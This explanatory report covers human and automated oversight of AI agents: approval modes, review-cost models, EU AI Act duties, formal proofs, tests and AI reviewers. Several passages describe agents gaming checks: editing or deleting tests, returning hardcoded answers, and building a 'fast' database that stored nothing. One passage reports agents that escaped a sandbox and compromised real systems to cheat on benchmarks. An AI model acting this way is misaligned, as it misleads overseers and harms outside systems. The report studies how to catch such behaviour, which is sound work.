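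The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than developers protecting their own code. The study also used clearly dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how people or the classifier would handle subtler ones. Anthropic sells the product and has an interest in reducing interruptions.

Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, the agent took a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures cover serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database. Users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, which could explain some of the gap.

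By August, users were approving 97% of permission prompts but rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presented. The difference suggests that people engage more with a few large decisions than with many small ones, though they may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach. That month, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its subscription plans, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

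### Counting the cost of a whole case

Measuring oversight one action at a time can make a process look more automatic than it is. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, give a formula for the cost of a whole case, such as one purchase from order to payment:

expected cost = (*a* × steps) + ((*h* − *a*) × steps sent to a person) + (*e* × wrong automatic steps)

Here *a* is the cost of an automatic step, *h* the cost of a step that a person handles, and *e* the penalty for an error. The numbers of steps are averages per case. Sending fewer steps to people lowers the second term but usually raises the third.

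The researchers applied this approach to a multinational company's purchasing log of 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million events. Their rule sent a step to a person if the situation was rare in the log, if past practice gave no clear next step, or if a lot of money was involved. At one setting, 72.2% of steps could run automatically, but only 49.6% of cases could run from start to finish without a person. At a stricter setting, 53.3% of steps could run automatically, but only 7.1% of cases could run without a person. A manager who knows only the share of automated steps might therefore greatly overestimate how many cases need no staff.

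They then simulated a simple agent that always chose the most common next step:

| Setting | Human steps per case | Cases with no wrong automatic step |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3.02 | 55.6% |
| Medium | 2.26 | 49.6% |
| Loose | 1.90 | 45.2% |

The published averages imply that moving from the strict to the loose setting saves about 1.1 human steps per case and adds about 0.6 wrong automatic steps. If a human step costs $5 more than an automatic one, the loose setting saves money only if a wrong step costs less than about $9. A wrong supplier payment would cost far more.

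These accuracy figures don't apply to current agents, because the simulated agent didn't understand the purchases. The study also counted any step that differed from the next one in the log as wrong, even if it would have been acceptable. It assumed that people handled every step correctly. The formula is still useful to a company that knows how often its agents make errors and how often its reviewers catch them.

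### Checking work that moves elsewhere

Approvals are also only part of the work of oversight. Shi and DiFranzo argue that when people supervise an agent less closely, the work of checking moves elsewhere. Someone has to set the agent's permissions before it starts and make sure the system keeps a usable record. Afterwards, someone has to check the result, repair any damage and deal with complaints. A company that removes 1,000 approvals a day should subtract the hours spent on these tasks from any saving it claims.

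They examined 63 public research papers, technical documents and other sources about agents to see which of these arrangements the sources described clearly:

| Arrangement | Sources that described it clearly |
|---|---|
| A record of the agent's actions | 37 |
| A checkpoint before an important action | 6 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 |
| A way to reverse or repair the effects | 2 |
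| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 |

A detailed record helps a developer find out why an agent cancelled a booking, but it doesn't restore the booking. Shi and DiFranzo would put a checkpoint before the cancellation or purchase to show the customer the exact itinerary, final price and restrictions. A general question such as "Shall I proceed?" would leave them guessing what they are approving.

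One researcher did the coding, and the sample favoured sources with a lot of technical detail. Many of the papers were about other subjects and would not be expected to describe complaints or repairs, and companies may have controls that they don't publish. The counts therefore don't show how often real systems lack these arrangements, but they give a buyer reason to ask a supplier about checkpoints and recovery, since public documents may not cover them.

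### What the law requires of the person

The European Union's AI Act sets specific human oversight duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, these include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that screens job applicants could fall under these rules, while one that fixes a shop's checkout code normally wouldn't.

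The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely. Providers must enable them to stay aware of automation bias.

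Article 14 requires the amount of oversight to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the way people use it. It doesn't require a person to approve every action. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

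Organisations that use high-risk systems have their own duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employee who approves hundreds of requests a day, with no time to read them and no power to refuse, would probably not meet this standard.

These duties do not yet apply in December 2026. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the fields listed above, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for systems in those fields and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the postponement. Article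 14 sets no minimum catch rate or review time, so companies will still have to decide how to show that their oversight is effective.

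## Checks a program can run: tests, proofs and reproduction

Programs can do some of the checks that people do. A program that recalculates invoices applies the same rule to the first invoice and the ten-thousandth, and costs almost nothing to run. But it checks only what someone set it up to check, so a company needs to know what a pass covers before it drops a human review.

### What a pass establishes

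| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, which run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones | The code gives the expected results on those inputs | All other inputs, and whether the expected results are right |
| Type and rule checkers, which look for forbidden patterns, such as adding a date to a price | The code contains none of the patterns the checker can detect | Whether the code does the right thing |
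| Recalculation from source data | The figures follow from the data and the formula | Whether the data are complete and the formula suits the question |
| Rerunning an experiment | Someone else can get the same result with the same method | Whether the method is sound |
| Machine-checked proof | A stated property holds for every input the statement covers | Whether people need that property or a different one |

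Recalculation is also useful outside software. If an agent reports quarterly sales of $412,000, a program can add up the orders and compare. A match means the agent did not invent or mistype the figure. But if the agent and the program both read a file that lacks the last week's orders, they will get the same wrong total. The program should therefore read the original order database, not a spreadsheet the agent prepared.

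Rerunning an experiment has a similar weakness, because it repeats any mistake in the settings. For Epoch AI's pilot experiment, a rerun with double the output limit would have been more informative than an exact repeat. Results also vary by chance, so someone has to decide beforehand how close the second result must be to the first.

A program that catches every error of one kind can still let more errors through overall if it replaces reviewers who also catch other kinds. Suppose that 120 of the 300 serious errors in the company's 10,000 monthly outputs are wrong calculations. Reviewers catch 96 of these and 84 of the other 180, which gives the 60% catch rate from the earlier example. If a program catches all 120 wrong calculations and reviewers keep looking for the rest, escaped errors fall from 120 to 96. If the company instead stops human review because every output now passes the program,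 escaped errors rise to 180.

The company can still save time by telling reviewers to stop checking the arithmetic. If checking it takes four of their 12 minutes, this would save about 670 hours a month.

### A specification, a proof and a checker

A test checks a program on one input at a time. *Formal verification* can cover every input at once by proving mathematically that the program has a certain property. The *specification* states that property precisely, and the *proof* is a series of logical steps showing that the program meets it. A small program called the *checker* examines each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

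A proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proofs an ideal job for language models, because the agent has to try again if the checker rejects its proof. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review the code.

How useful the proof is depends on the specification. Suppose the online shop asks an agent for a function that sorts refunds from smallest to largest, and the specification requires only that each amount in the output be at least as large as the one before it. The agent's function goes through the list and keeps an amount only if it is at least as large as the last one it kept. Given refunds of $20, $50, $30, $50 and $10, it returns $20, $50 and $50, which meets the specification but omits the $30 and $10 refunds.

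The output starts as an empty list, which is in order. Each next amount keeps it in order, because the function either drops the amount or, if it is large enough, adds it to the end. The output is therefore in order for every possible list. This proof is valid, and a checker would accept it, but the shop has lost two refunds worth $40.

Stronger requirements rule out more wrong answers:

| What the specification requires | A wrong output that still passes |
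|---|---|
| The amounts are in order | $20, $50, $50 |
| They are in order, and there are as many as in the input | $0, $0, $0, $0, $0 |
| They are in order, and every amount in the input appears | $10, $20, $30, $50 |
| They are in order, and each amount appears exactly as often as in the input | None |

The last version has two conditions. For any positions *i* < *j*, output(*i*) ≤ output(*j*), and every amount *v* appears as many times in the output as in the input. The agent's function fails the second condition, so there can be no valid proof that it meets the specification. Even this specification isn't enough if each refund also has a customer's name, because it doesn't require each name to stay with its amount.

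An ordinary test would also have caught the lost refunds, if someone had written down the correct order for those five amounts. Although it covers only one list, the test checks the whole output, not just the one property that the first proof established for every list. A few worked examples written by a person are therefore worth keeping, even for code with a proof.

The reviewer still has to read the specification and ask what a useless program could do and still satisfy it, but no longer has to read the function or the proof. This can mean far less reading. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the software library behind the messaging app Signal. The agents generated about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications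 and a description of how the processor executes instructions. At an assumed 200 lines an hour, a person would need 130 hours to read the trusted lines and 32,500 hours to read the proof.

### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem applied formal verification to 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the libraries' compiled code and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

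The project started from tests that the libraries already had. A *fuzz test* feeds a library a huge number of generated inputs and checks for crashes, but it can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible 16-byte inputs, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 10^25 years.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that each of 239 test programs exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. A memory-safety error occurs when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, which attackers can often exploit. A checker called Rocq accepted the proofs. The work took a few weeks, whereas earlier projects of this kind took experts years.

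The guarantee covers only single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors, and it assumes a mathematical model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory. Ordinary servers mostly use x86 processors, so a company that runs the same library on them is running a different compiled program, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Proofs for x86 are harder but possible. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes one that covers a Linux process running a complete x86 program from start to finish.

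Claude also patched some of the bugs it found, and a proof about the patched code doesn't protect anyone who still runs the old version. Anthropic published specifications for some programs that it could not prove met them, so the 123 libraries don't show how often an attempt succeeds.

"Does not crash" is a convenient specification because people can write it once and reuse it without knowing what a library is for. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* claims more generally that human oversight can stay constant as the number of verified tasks grows, if people define once how to generate the specifications for a whole class of tasks, such as translating programs from one language to another. The company is making this claim about its own method, which works only if success means the same thing for every task in the class.

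An image library that swapped red and blue in every picture would still pass the no-crash proof. This is a *logic bug*, in which software breaks unwritten rules about how it should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A library's developers can make the proof cover some of these bugs by writing the rules as assertions, since the property Claude proved includes having no failed assertions.

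### Seventeen million lines that nobody read

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, is about where the zeta function equals zero, which affects how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, in 17 million lines of the proof language Lean. Reading it at one line a second would take more than two years of full-time work. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

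They had checked four things. The first was that the theorem was stated correctly. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that Alpöge therefore couldn't word the statement to suit the proof.

Next, dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof file. Two independent programs then confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code matched the one in Mathlib exactly. Finally, several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. The checkers worked on the exported file, which can't run any code, so nothing hidden in the 17 million lines could have interfered with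 them.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives the details of many of these checks. One checker took 28 minutes and another took just over three. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, because an extra axiom could assume the result being proved. Claude Code ran these checks, but readers don't have to rely on its report because anyone can download the files and repeat them.

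Older versions of two checkers stopped because they didn't support one of the constructions in the proof. Sutherland recorded this as "declined", which is neither a pass nor a rejection. Companies need this category too, because people can easily mistake a check that never ran for one that found no problems.

A person still has to read the statement, which requires that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even numbers, has a real part of one half. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* notes that no program can confirm that such lines mean what mathematicians mean by them. If someone forgot to exclude the negative even numbers, they would notice, because the statement would be false and the proof would fail. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because it can still be proved. For example, a statement that covered only zeros with an imaginary part between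 0 and 1,000 would be provable, but mathematicians established that long ago. The release also proves theorems about related functions, and three of those statements originated in the release, so they needed a fresh reading.

According to KIberblick, nobody yet understood the proof when the community certified it. Mathematicians could know that the theorem is true without understanding the proof, but someone who receives a market analysis usually needs the reasoning as well as the conclusion.

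### Specifications that miss the point

Most business software has no vetted definition in a library, so someone has to write one, and increasingly an AI does. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects evidence that AI models often write these definitions incorrectly. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, but most of their evidence comes from other researchers.

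One AI system had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system restricted *x* to whole numbers without saying so. No whole number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. In another study, 89.5% of an agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful.

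Some proofs are about a description of the program rather than the program itself, and that description can also be wrong. When researchers asked Claude to describe how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement, it gave essentially the textbook algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for matching the code. Proofs about compiled programs, like those for the 123 libraries, avoid this problem, though they still depend on an accurate model of the processor and operating system.

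Bugs can also be in software that was assumed correct in the proof. jmason.ie (2026) quotes an account of 105 million test runs on a program verified in Lean. The tests found no memory errors in the application code, but they found two bugs that the proof didn't cover. One would have let an attacker make the program unavailable, and no specification ruled this out. The other was a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs.

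The people responsible for a piece of code often know which properties matter, and asking them takes very little effort compared with proving the wrong property. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* describes asking the maintainer of Binder, a Linux driver, before trying to prove anything about it. The maintainer named two properties: no input from other programs should make the driver crash, and its clean-up should exactly match the objects it had processed.

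### Repairs that pass the tests and stay vulnerable

Tests are much more common than proofs, but they can miss serious faults. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave seven agent systems 150 Python tasks that involved writing secure code or repairing a known vulnerability, and analysed 1,030 runs. They first checked whether the code was valid and passed the available functional tests. If it did, they searched it for dangerous patterns with a security scanner and a scoring rule, and a person reviewed whatever these flagged.

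There were 170 confirmed silent failures, or 16.5% of the runs. The agent left out a necessary protection in 82 of these, added an inadequate one in 36, and introduced a new vulnerability in 52.

In one task, the original code built a system command from a user's input, so an attacker could insert their own command. The agent limited the length of the input and renamed some variables but left the vulnerability in place. The repair passed because the tests used only harmless inputs.

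At least 16.5% of the repairs that passed the tests were silent failures, and the share is higher if some of the 1,030 runs failed the tests. The researchers would also have missed any vulnerability that neither automatic check flagged. But every agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and all the tasks were about security, so the study can't show how often today's agents make such mistakes in ordinary work. The problem can still arise with any model, because tests with harmless inputs can't reveal what an attacker could do.

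Some of the agent systems included an AI reviewer, which didn't stop the confirmed failures either. By design, an automatic check had flagged all 170 before a person looked at them. A company that relies on functional tests could therefore add a security scanner and have people review only what it flags, but it would first need to measure how often the scanner raises false alarms.

### When the agent controls the tests

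Tests that an agent writes for its own code are weaker evidence than independent tests, as Wang, Yang and colleagues pointed out. Suppose independent tests would catch 80% of an agent's misunderstandings. If the agent repeats half of its misunderstandings in its own tests, those tests will catch only about 40%. They will still all pass, and the agent may write more of them than a person would have, making the work look better checked.

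An agent that can change the tests can pass them without writing correct code. It can delete a failing test, replace the expected result with whatever the code produces, or write code that recognises the test's input and returns the right answer for that input only. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in July 2026 in which agents working on cybersecurity benchmarks escaped their restricted environment, reached the internet and compromised real systems in an attempt to cheat.

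The shop can keep its acceptance tests where the agent has no permission to edit them, and run them on a separate machine. It can also hide some of the tests from the agent. If the agent's code passes 98% of the visible tests but only 80% of similar hidden ones, the agent has probably fitted its code to the visible tests. When a test has to change because the shop wants something different, a person should approve the change. The change is usually a few lines, so a person can check it even when nobody has time to read the code.

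The same precaution applies to proofs, because an agent that can't prove a difficult statement might prove an easier one instead. Chaudhuri and colleagues prevent this by accepting a proof only if Lean's checker confirms it against the approved specification. The Lean community similarly compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's.

### Requirements that appear only in use

An agent can also exploit a test without changing it. Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The new version was six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it didn't store anything. The test values were predictable, so the program generated them again whenever the test read them.

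Krentsel and colleagues use this case to explain two gaps that remain even after a perfect proof. The *requirement gap* is the difference between what people want and what they have written down. Here, nobody had written that the database must keep the values users give it. The *model gap* is the difference between the conditions the tests or proof assume and those in real use, where values are unpredictable. Unpredictable test values would have exposed this program, but the requirement would still have been missing.

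They argue that nobody can be sure of closing either gap for software in a changing world. People often find it easier to judge a result than to state the rule behind their judgement. They also find out what they want by using a product. For example, a company may not realise that large refunds need a person's approval until an agent processes the first refund of more than $1,000. Conditions also change after the tests. A driver update, for instance, can leave a program with too little memory to run.

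The proposed remedy is to keep checking after release. A company would monitor the software, limit the damage it can do, and use the findings to revise the requirements and tests. The agent then has to meet the revised requirements and pass the revised tests, and people keep the final say on important judgements.

The argument is convincing for software that many people use in different ways, but it hardly applies to the Riemann hypothesis, whose definition won't change when someone uses it. It also doesn't show how many errors come from these two gaps. Some errors come from tests that cover too few cases, and better tests or a proof can catch those before release.

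Learning from use also means a customer may be the first to encounter an error. That is acceptable for a badly sorted list, but not for a wrong drug dose or a payment the company can't recover. For those, the company has to look for missing requirements in trials where mistakes do no harm. When a complaint reveals a missing requirement, the company can write a test for it and run that test on work it has already accepted, which may find the same error before another customer does.

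## Using AI systems to review agent work

A program can check work only against rules that someone has written down. An AI reviewer can compare a contract summary with the contract and point out that the summary omits the termination clause, even if nobody told it to look for one. In 2024, OpenAI built an early AI reviewer called CriticGPT, which helped people grade code written by ChatGPT by looking for mistakes in it. According to The Decoder's *CriticGPT*, OpenAI found that people with this help gave better assessments than people without it in 60% of cases.

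CriticGPT only advised a person, but some current AI reviewers decide by themselves whether work goes ahead. If they miss an error, the work may be used without any person having checked it.

### What the reviewer sees and returns

In the simplest arrangement, the AI reviewer sees only what the agent changed. For the discount fix in the online shop, it would see six lines of code but not the refund feature that depends on them. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when OpenAI gave it access to all of a project's code and let it run programs. For a market analysis, the equivalent would be to let the reviewer open the cited sources and recalculate the figures.

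Some information can make an AI reviewer worse at catching problems. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (Zhou, 2026) describes an AI reviewer that keeps no memory of earlier versions of the work. It works this way because other researchers had found that AI reviewers were more likely to approve vulnerable code if told that someone had already approved it.

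An AI reviewer can return a verdict, a list of findings or a corrected version. In OpenAI's Auto-review, a separate agent gives verdicts, approving or denying actions that would take a coding agent outside its restricted environment, so the user doesn't have to decide (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). OpenAI's code reviewer writes comments and leaves the decision to the author of the code.

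Letting the reviewer correct the work is riskier, because it can break something that was right. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming problems and review each other's drafts as well as their own. The reviewer submitted the final program but couldn't run any code. The table gives the share of final programs that passed hidden tests:

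| Who wrote the draft | No review | Claude reviewed it | Codex reviewed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Codex reviewed Claude's drafts, it repaired three programs and broke 13 that had worked. A reviewer that could run tests would probably have noticed some of the damage. The results also suggest comparing review with the simpler option of using a better agent. Claude working alone passed slightly more tests than Codex with Claude as its reviewer, and it cost $0.23 per problem instead of $0.44.

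### Choosing a threshold

An AI reviewer can report only serious problems that it is sure of, or everything that looks suspicious. Reporting more usually catches more errors and raises more false alarms. OpenAI's developers want a finding to appear only if its expected benefit is positive:

(*p* × cost of the error) − cost of checking the finding − ((1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm)

Here *p* is the probability that the finding is correct. Suppose checking a finding takes ten minutes of a person's time, worth $10, and a false alarm causes another $20 of unnecessary work. If the error would cost $200, the reviewer should report it when *p* is above about 14%. If it would cost only $15, *p* would have to be above 86%. A reviewer that used a single threshold for all findings would therefore leave out some serious errors or report too many trivial ones.

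OpenAI accepted that its AI code reviewer would miss somewhat more errors in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that raises them too often. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside the company, and authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to code changes.

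These figures suggest that many of the comments were useful, but they don't measure how many errors the reviewer missed. They also don't measure how often it was right, since authors often had Codex make the change and may sometimes have acted on a mistaken comment. Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on errors that people had already found. When they gave it less computing power, its catch rate fell faster on AI-written code than on code written by people. A company that saves money by giving the reviewer less computing power could therefore weaken its checks most on code written by agents.

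### The astrophysics test

Zhou measured missed errors and false alarms, using a set of agents that analyse data from an X-ray telescope. When the agents need a new analysis tool, one of them writes it. The tool must pass automatic checks, which include running its tests twice and searching for phrases that often accompany invented data. An AI model from a different provider then reviews the code. If the tool passes both stages, the agents can use it, and a person decides later whether to add it to the trusted collection.

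Zhou planted 65 defects in copies of this software, including invented values, an angle with the wrong sign and tests that could never fail. Another 69 changes had no planted defect and served as controls. GPT-5.6 Sol was the reviewer in the main test.

| Result | Planted defects | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks stopped it | 18 | 0 |
| AI reviewer rejected it | 46 | 40 |
| It passed both | 1 | 29 |

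All the checks together stopped 64 of the 65 defects. The one that got through was a test that checked nothing. When Zhou turned off the AI review, 46 of the 65 got through, so the automatic checks could not have replaced it.

However, the reviewer also rejected 58% of the controls. Even if it couldn't tell good code from bad, it would have rejected about 27 of the 47 defects that reached it at that rate. Zhou therefore had a language model read the reasons for each rejection. Of the 46, 44 named the planted defect, which is much better evidence than the rejections alone that the reviewer understood what was wrong.

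The 58% is harder to interpret. The reviewer mostly objected that a control's tests were incomplete, and Zhou found that most of its objections pointed to real weaknesses. Whether those objections count as false alarms depends on whether the company would want to fix such weaknesses before using the code.

Zhou also tried eight models from five providers as the reviewer. They caught 31 to 46 of the 47 defects that reached them (66% to 98%) and rejected 0 to 40 of the 69 controls. The three GPT models caught the most defects and rejected the most controls. These three models sometimes gave different verdicts when Zhou resubmitted the same code.

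If a company used GPT-5.6 Sol to review the 10,000 monthly outputs from the earlier example and got the same rates, the model would catch about 294 of the 300 serious errors but also reject about 5,600 correct outputs. If a person spent 12 minutes on each rejected output, human review would take almost 1,200 hours, compared with 2,000 for reviewing everything. A reviewer that caught 66% of errors and raised no false alarms would reduce human review to about 40 hours but miss about 102 errors. Even a model that rejected none of the 69 controls could have an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 4%, or roughly 400 false alarms a month.

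In Zhou's system, another agent repairs rejected code, so a false alarm uses computing time rather than a person's time. A strict reviewer is therefore practical, though it can still stop useful work. An agent normally gets five attempts to satisfy the reviewer. When Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the same tool in ten trials, three ended without a usable tool because the reviewer rejected the last attempt. In an analysis meant to reproduce 14 published measurements, the reviewer rejected all five versions of the new code, and the agents managed only eight of the measurements, using tools they already had.

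The 98% catch rate is probably higher than the same reviewer would achieve elsewhere. Eleven of the planted defects copied errors that the AI reviewer had flagged in earlier work, so it could already detect errors of that kind. The test also covered only one field and one set of tools.

### Failed reviews that look complete

A reviewer can also fail without reading the work. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, describe software that sends a coding agent's finished answer to a model from another provider. They tested it on 20 answers to questions about a real codebase. For eight of them, the reviewer raised at least one point that would have substantially improved the answer.

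With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from 19.1% to 63.9%. The tasks came from an agent rather than ordinary users. A Claude model decided which findings mattered, even though Claude had written or reviewed every answer. The pilot shows that such reviews can find important problems, but it gives only a rough idea of how often, and it can't show how many problems the reviewer missed.

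Xu and Chen's more widely useful finding was that their own software had counted interrupted reviews as complete. If the connection broke and the reviewer received only 1% of the text, it could still return a tidy verdict with no complaints, and an early version of the software recorded this as a completed review. After fixing that fault, they found that the software also accepted a review cancelled at the last moment. Later they found that it counted a review as complete if the reviewing program crashed after producing a verdict.

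The crash fault was discovered during a follow-up study. The software hadn't recorded whether each reviewing program had ended normally, so Xu and Chen couldn't tell which of their first 25 observations were affected. They excluded all 25 and started again.

Suppose 5% of a company's AI reviews fail in this way and the software records them as having found no problems. Of the 10,000 monthly outputs, 500 would go unreviewed, and they would contain about 15 serious errors. A reviewer that catches 90% of errors in the outputs it reviews would catch only 85.5% of errors overall. To prevent this, the software should check and record, for each review, whether the reviewer received the whole text, gave a usable answer and ended normally. If any of these checks fails, the software should mark the review as failed and repeat it or send the output to a person.

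### Two reviewers that miss the same errors

If one AI reviewer misses 20% of errors, adding another may seem an easy way to catch most of the rest. Two reviewers that each miss 20% would jointly miss only 4% if their misses were independent, because 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. But errors that one model finds hard are often hard for another. If both reviewers have the same miss rate *m* and their misses have a correlation *r*, the share that both miss is:

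*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

A correlation of 0 means the misses are independent, and a correlation of 1 means the reviewers miss exactly the same errors. With a miss rate of *m* = 0.2 and a correlation of *r* = 0.5, both reviewers miss 12% of errors (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16). Out of 300 errors, one reviewer would miss 60 and the pair would miss 36. With independent misses, the pair would miss only 12, so the correlation halves the number of extra errors the second reviewer catches, from 48 to 24.

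Ghanem uses a model from earlier research on software reliability to show that more errors get past review when the tasks an agent finds hard are also hard for the reviewer. Suppose an agent produces 10,000 outputs, half from easy tasks and half from hard ones. On easy tasks, the agent makes errors 1% of the time and the reviewer misses 10% of them. On hard tasks, the agent makes errors 5% of the time and the reviewer misses 50% of them. Multiplying the average error rate (3%) by the average miss rate (30%) gives an estimate of 90 missed errors. The actual number is 130, because most of the errors are in the hard tasks, where the reviewer misses half of them.

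*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found overlapping errors across more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, each AI reviewer may therefore become more accurate, but adding a second one may help less.

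They also had models judge other models' answers. A judge tended to overrate models weaker than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake. This bias was often larger for models from the judge's own provider, which fits Epoch AI's finding that models preferred their own output to better human work.

A bigger panel doesn't solve the problem. For *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven model families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula turns this into the number of independent judges that would provide about as much information:

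9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two similar sets of questions, the best model beat the panel. Even when all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time.

The questions were short, and some were ambiguous enough that people disagreed too, so the 0.39 figure may not apply to errors in code or contracts. The comparison with the best single model also slightly understates the panel's usefulness, because a company wouldn't know in advance which model was best. Still, when several AI reviewers agree, a company shouldn't count each one as a separate confirmation.

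### Changing the model, the information or the method

A company can try to reduce this overlap by using a reviewer from a different provider. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two fresh Claude sessions together found 42.7% of the errors. One Claude session and one review by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

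Some of this gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, rather than from its being a different model. On the 29 pieces of work that allowed a comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Reviewers from another provider also weren't always better. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored no higher than a fresh Claude session.

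Researchers can also easily mistake ordinary variation for a real difference between models. Kwon points out that when two models find different errors, researchers need to know how much one model's findings change between runs. In Song's experiment, two Claude sessions shared 52% of the errors that either found, while Claude and GPT-5.4 shared 46%, so changing the provider seems to have reduced the overlap only a little. The published counts imply a correlation of about 0.3 between Claude's misses and GPT-5.4's.

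The automatic scoring may have favoured the mixed pair, because it compared findings with Korean descriptions of the errors and many of the Claude reviews were in English. Song's results are clearer on second reviews by the same model. A second review in the same conversation, where Claude could see its first, had the worst overall score of the ten set-ups.

Giving reviewers different information can matter more than using different models. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, simulated agents that wanted to change databases, permissions and other systems. An action might look safe in an old copy of the data but be unsafe by the time the agent took it, for example because someone had withdrawn approval. Two AI reviews had to agree before an action could go ahead. The table gives the share of unsafe actions that they approved:

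| Reviewing models | Both used the same data source | The second used an independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model twice | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Two different models | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Two different models given the same outdated data could both read it correctly and still reach the wrong answer. A single review that used an independent source approved 37.3% of unsafe actions, far fewer than two different models approved when they shared a source. This is a good reason to have the shop's second reviewer check refunds against bank records.

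The independent source also led to more false alarms. The first model wrongly rejected 12% of safe actions with the shared source and 26.5% with the independent one, and the other model's rate rose from 31% to 63%. Zheng and colleagues used small models that can run on an ordinary computer and deliberately made outdated data common. The independent source did not give the same benefit in a separate test on financial questions. More capable reviewers might do better with it, and companies with reliable data probably have less to gain from it.

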